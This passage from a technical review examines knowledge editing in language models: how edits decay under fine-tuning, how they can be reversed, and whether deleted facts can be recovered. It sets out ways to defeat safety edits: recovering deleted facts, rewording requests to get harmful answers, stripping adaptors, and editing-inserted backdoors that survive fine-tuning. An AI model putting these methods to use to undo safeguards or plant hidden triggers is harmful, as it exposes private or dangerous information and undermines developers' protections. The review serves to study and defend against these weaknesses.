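The highest flip ratio reported for zsRE is 25.27%, for GPT-J after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and LoRA training. However, the published flip ratios are inconsistent with the success rates. With DoRA instead of LoRA, success fell by 66 points, yet the ratio is zero. With 10,000 CounterFact edits by MEMIT and LoRA training, success fell by only 4.76 points, yet the ratio is 22.39%. The researchers explain gaps like the second one by edits that began working only after the training, but 99.1% of those edits had already succeeded, so fewer than 1% could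 have done so. Either the two measures count success differently or some of the figures are wrong. The success rates are safer to rely on.

### Why edits decay

Cheng and colleagues compared the models' activations before and after each step. Fine-tuning changed them far more than editing did, and in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's change. Edits that later disappeared had changed the activations less than edits that survived, though this comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind.

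AlphaEdit's edits often decayed more than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit changes weights in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning can overwrite these edits because changes in those directions barely affect the training loss.

This explanation is incomplete, because the lack of a penalty does not itself change the weights. In plain gradient descent, each training token changes a matrix by an error signal multiplied by that token's key. If the keys from the training text had no component along the directions AlphaEdit uses, this rule would leave AlphaEdit's changes intact. They could still change in practice, because practical training methods follow the rule only loosely and the keys from new training text may lie partly along directions absent from the Wikipedia sample.

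Training may instead move the key. AlphaEdit's correction depends only on the part of a key that lies in the rarely used directions. Suppose a key has a length of 10 and this part has a length of 1. If training changes the lower layers and shifts the key by a tenth of its length, the shift could cancel that part and remove the correction's effect.

Another experiment in the paper shows that an edit can fail even when the edited weights stay the same. Cheng and colleagues edited Llama2 with AlphaEdit, then trained only the layers that AlphaEdit had not changed. Success on CounterFact fell from 96% to 72% for 100 edits, and from 100% to 60% for 1,000. Either the lower layers were now supplying different keys, or the higher layers were using the edited layers' output differently.

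When the researchers trained only the edited layers, success fell to 66% and 58%. The model also learned its new task less well, with an average score of 65% after 100 edits, compared with 81% when they trained only the other layers.

The paper concludes that training only some of the layers removes more edits than training all of them. But its scores for training all the layers of Llama2, 98.00% and 90.55%, are the same as its DoRA results for GPT-2 XL. Elsewhere it gives DoRA results for Llama2 of 61.00% and 56.90%. If those are the right figures, training all the layers removed slightly more edits than training either group of layers alone.

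### Edited facts compared with pretrained ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it learned in pretraining. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested whether edited facts are forgotten more easily. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL and chose 150 facts that the model already predicted with some confidence, editing 50 and leaving 100 unchanged.

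The researchers edited the model with ROME, MEMIT, plain fine-tuning of one layer, or MALMEN, a trained editor similar to MEND. They then trained each edited model further on web text, other facts, film-review classification, or instructions with answers. They removed training text that shared keywords with the tested facts so that this training could not directly contradict or reinforce them.

After editing, the model gave the right answer for about 80% of the unedited facts, down from 100%, and later training hardly changed this figure. Edited facts generally lasted less well, but much depended on the method and the training data. ROME's edits held up poorly in three of the four kinds of training, but they lasted better than any other method's when the training data consisted of short factual statements like the edits themselves. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts,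 except with that kind of data. Instruction training on Llama3-8B gave similar results to those on GPT-2 XL.

Later training can weaken an edit even when the model initially gives the edited answer a high probability. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. Training for less than half a pass through the web text reduced this to 29.7%, and after two passes "Intel" was the most likely answer. The true answer, "Microsoft", did not return to the top three.

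When later training undid an edit, the model often gave a related wrong answer instead of the old one, which Wen and Zhang take as a sign that ROME is good at erasing the old fact. But Holmov and colleagues recovered most old answers from ROME-edited models with a single mask. Even if the information is still there, there is no particular reason to expect training on unrelated text to bring back the old answer.

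Wen and Zhang also tried to protect edits by freezing layers. Training five layers centred on the edited one preserved the edited facts least well. Edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones when the edit was in layer 1 and only the layers after the 40th of 48 were trained. Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the edited layers did not preserve the edits. The two results may be compatible, because training only layers above the edit leaves its key unchanged, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained all the unedited layers, including any below the edit.

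An operator could try this kind of freezing with DELMAN, which edits layers 7 and 8. It would not work for DINM on Mistral-7B, because the edit is in the last layer, which leaves no later layers to train. A model with frozen layers also needs more training to reach the same performance and has less capacity to learn.

### Undoing an edit on purpose

An operator may want to undo an edit that was mistaken or harmful. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested whether a second edit can reverse the first. They wrote a false CounterFact statement into GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, then used the same method to write the true answer back.

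The true answer again became more probable than the false one in at least 98.9% of cases. With ROME and MEMIT, the score on similar subjects also returned to about 78% for GPT-2 XL and 84% for GPT-J, close to other researchers' measurements for the unedited models.

The third method, FT-L without its usual limit on weight changes, gave a less reassuring result on GPT-J. Its score on similar subjects was 10% after the first edit and 99% after the second, and the second score was well above the unedited model's. In CounterFact, these prompts have the same true answer as the edited fact, so the second edit had probably made the model give that answer too readily.

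Opposite edits also failed to repair the worst damage, which came from four of the 1,000 ROME edits. The same four statements made perplexity rise sharply in both models, and reversing the edits did not bring it back to normal. In two cases, average perplexity across the two models rose even further. Caddeo and colleagues note that all four statements concern places. Their subjects ("Chicago", "Arthur", "Moscow" and "Bay") are also single words at the start of the prompt, the same pattern that Yang and colleagues found in earlier ROME collapses. An operator who saved the original matrix can restore it, which is safer than making a second edit.

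Other people can reverse edits too, even without a copy of the original weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed single ROME edits to facts using only the edited model, restoring the original answer in 62% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B and up to 94% on GPT-2 XL. They intend the method as a defence against malicious edits, but it would be equally useful for removing protective ones.

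### Defences against recovering deleted facts

An edit meant to remove private or dangerous information has to prevent its recovery as well as change the model's usual answer. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) found that people with access to a model's weights can often recover facts that an edit was supposed to delete, and that people who can only ask the model questions sometimes can too.

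They tested six editing objectives as defences, using ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J. The table gives the percentage of deleted CounterFact facts that they still recovered, so lower is better. A fact counts as recovered if it is among 20 candidate answers. This is a strict standard for the defence, but a list of 20 candidates that includes someone's telephone number still compromises their privacy. Where the attacker has access to the weights, the table shows the more successful of two attacks.

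| What the edit trains the model to do | ROME, weights | ROME, questions only | MEMIT, weights | MEMIT, questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer | 100 | 20 | 99 | 36 |
| Give a fixed, empty reply | 38 | 29 | 73 | 49 |
| Make the true answer improbable | 25 | 23 | 46 | 34 |
| Do the same for rewordings of the question | 61 | 29 | 62 | 42 |
| Keep the answer out of the top predictions at intermediate layers too | 20 | 28 | 38 | 43 |
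| Make the predictions at intermediate layers as uncertain as possible | 2 | 28 | 39 | 51 |

With ROME, the last defence worked very well against attackers who hold the weights but did little against those who can only ask the model questions. With MEMIT, it was much weaker against both. Patil and colleagues conclude that no single defence protects against every attack they tried.

Training on rewordings did not help against new rewordings. More aggressive edits reduced recovery through questions but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

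A fixed refusal, such as DELMAN's, is most like the fixed, empty reply in the table. Patil and colleagues tested only facts with one-word answers, so their figures do not apply directly to instructions for a harmful act. Their results still show that a model can reliably give a stock reply while the information it replaces remains recoverable.

### What training does to an adaptor

Anyone with the model's weights can detach an adaptor and fully restore the old behaviour, but reversing a weight edit without the original weights works only some of the time.

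Later training can disable a GRACE edit because GRACE's keys come from the model as it was before that training. In GPT2-XL the keys come from layer 36, so training can change 35 whole layers beneath them. If training shifts the hidden state for an edited prompt by a vector δ, the new hidden state lies at a distance ‖δ‖ from the prompt's key. The edit stops working once ‖δ‖ reaches the deferral radius, even if a user repeats the edited prompt word for word.

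In the two-dimensional example used earlier, the attack on the cash machine had its key at (0, 0) with a radius of 1, and the customer's harmless question was at (0, 1.2). Suppose later training lowers the second coordinate of every hidden state by 1.1 but leaves the codebook unchanged. The attack moves to (0, −1.1), outside the radius, and the customer's question moves to (0, 0.1), inside it. The model now answers the attacker and refuses the customer.

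Adaptors with other routers would react differently:

- HoReN compares directions, so it ignores changes in the length of a hidden state. With its threshold of 0.85, an edited prompt can turn by about 32 degrees before it misses its own key. A rewording has less room because it starts further away.
- WISE measures the difference between a matrix and its edited copy. If training changes the original matrix and not the copy, even unrelated prompts will show a difference and may go to the copy.
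- SERAC's router reads text and a separate model writes the answer, so training the main model should affect neither.

A brief search found no direct test of these predictions. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who trained only the layers that AlphaEdit had not edited. There too, the stored correction stayed the same while the rest of the model changed, and many edits failed. An adaptor with a fixed radius might do worse, because it switches off completely at the boundary, whereas a weight edit weakens gradually as its key moves.

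Repairing a codebook should be fairly quick if the operator has kept the prompts and the wanted answers. The operator runs each prompt through the retrained model to get a new key, and the editor finds a new value where the old one no longer works. At the 0.13 seconds per edit that Hartvigsen and colleagues measured on GPT2-XL, rebuilding 10,000 entries would take about 22 minutes. They meant GRACE for fixes between rounds of retraining, so a codebook would not normally need to outlast the next round. The operator could also add some of the corrections to the new training data.

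### Hosted models and released weights

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who holds the weights. When a company hosts a model, users can only send it prompts, so they cannot detach an adaptor, remove DINM's suffix or reverse a weight edit. They can still reword their requests, and the results for questions alone in the table above show that this can be enough to get a harmful answer.

The host also decides when to train the model and can retest every edit afterwards. If it made 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J and then trained the model with LoRA, for example, it would have to repeat roughly one edit in seven. If customers can fine-tune their own copies, each copy needs the same check.

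A developer who releases the weights gives up this control. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that model-sharing platforms let anyone download a model, change it and upload it again without any check on what has changed. Someone who fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose may remove a safety edit without knowing it was there. A weight edit at least comes with the model file, whereas an adaptor protects later users only if everyone who passes the model on includes it and their software can run it.

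Edit decay is too unreliable to clean malicious edits out of downloaded models. Nearly all of the MEMIT edits to GPT-J survived full fine-tuning, and Youssef and colleagues cite a study in which backdoors (hidden triggers for a chosen response) that attackers could insert by editing also survived it.
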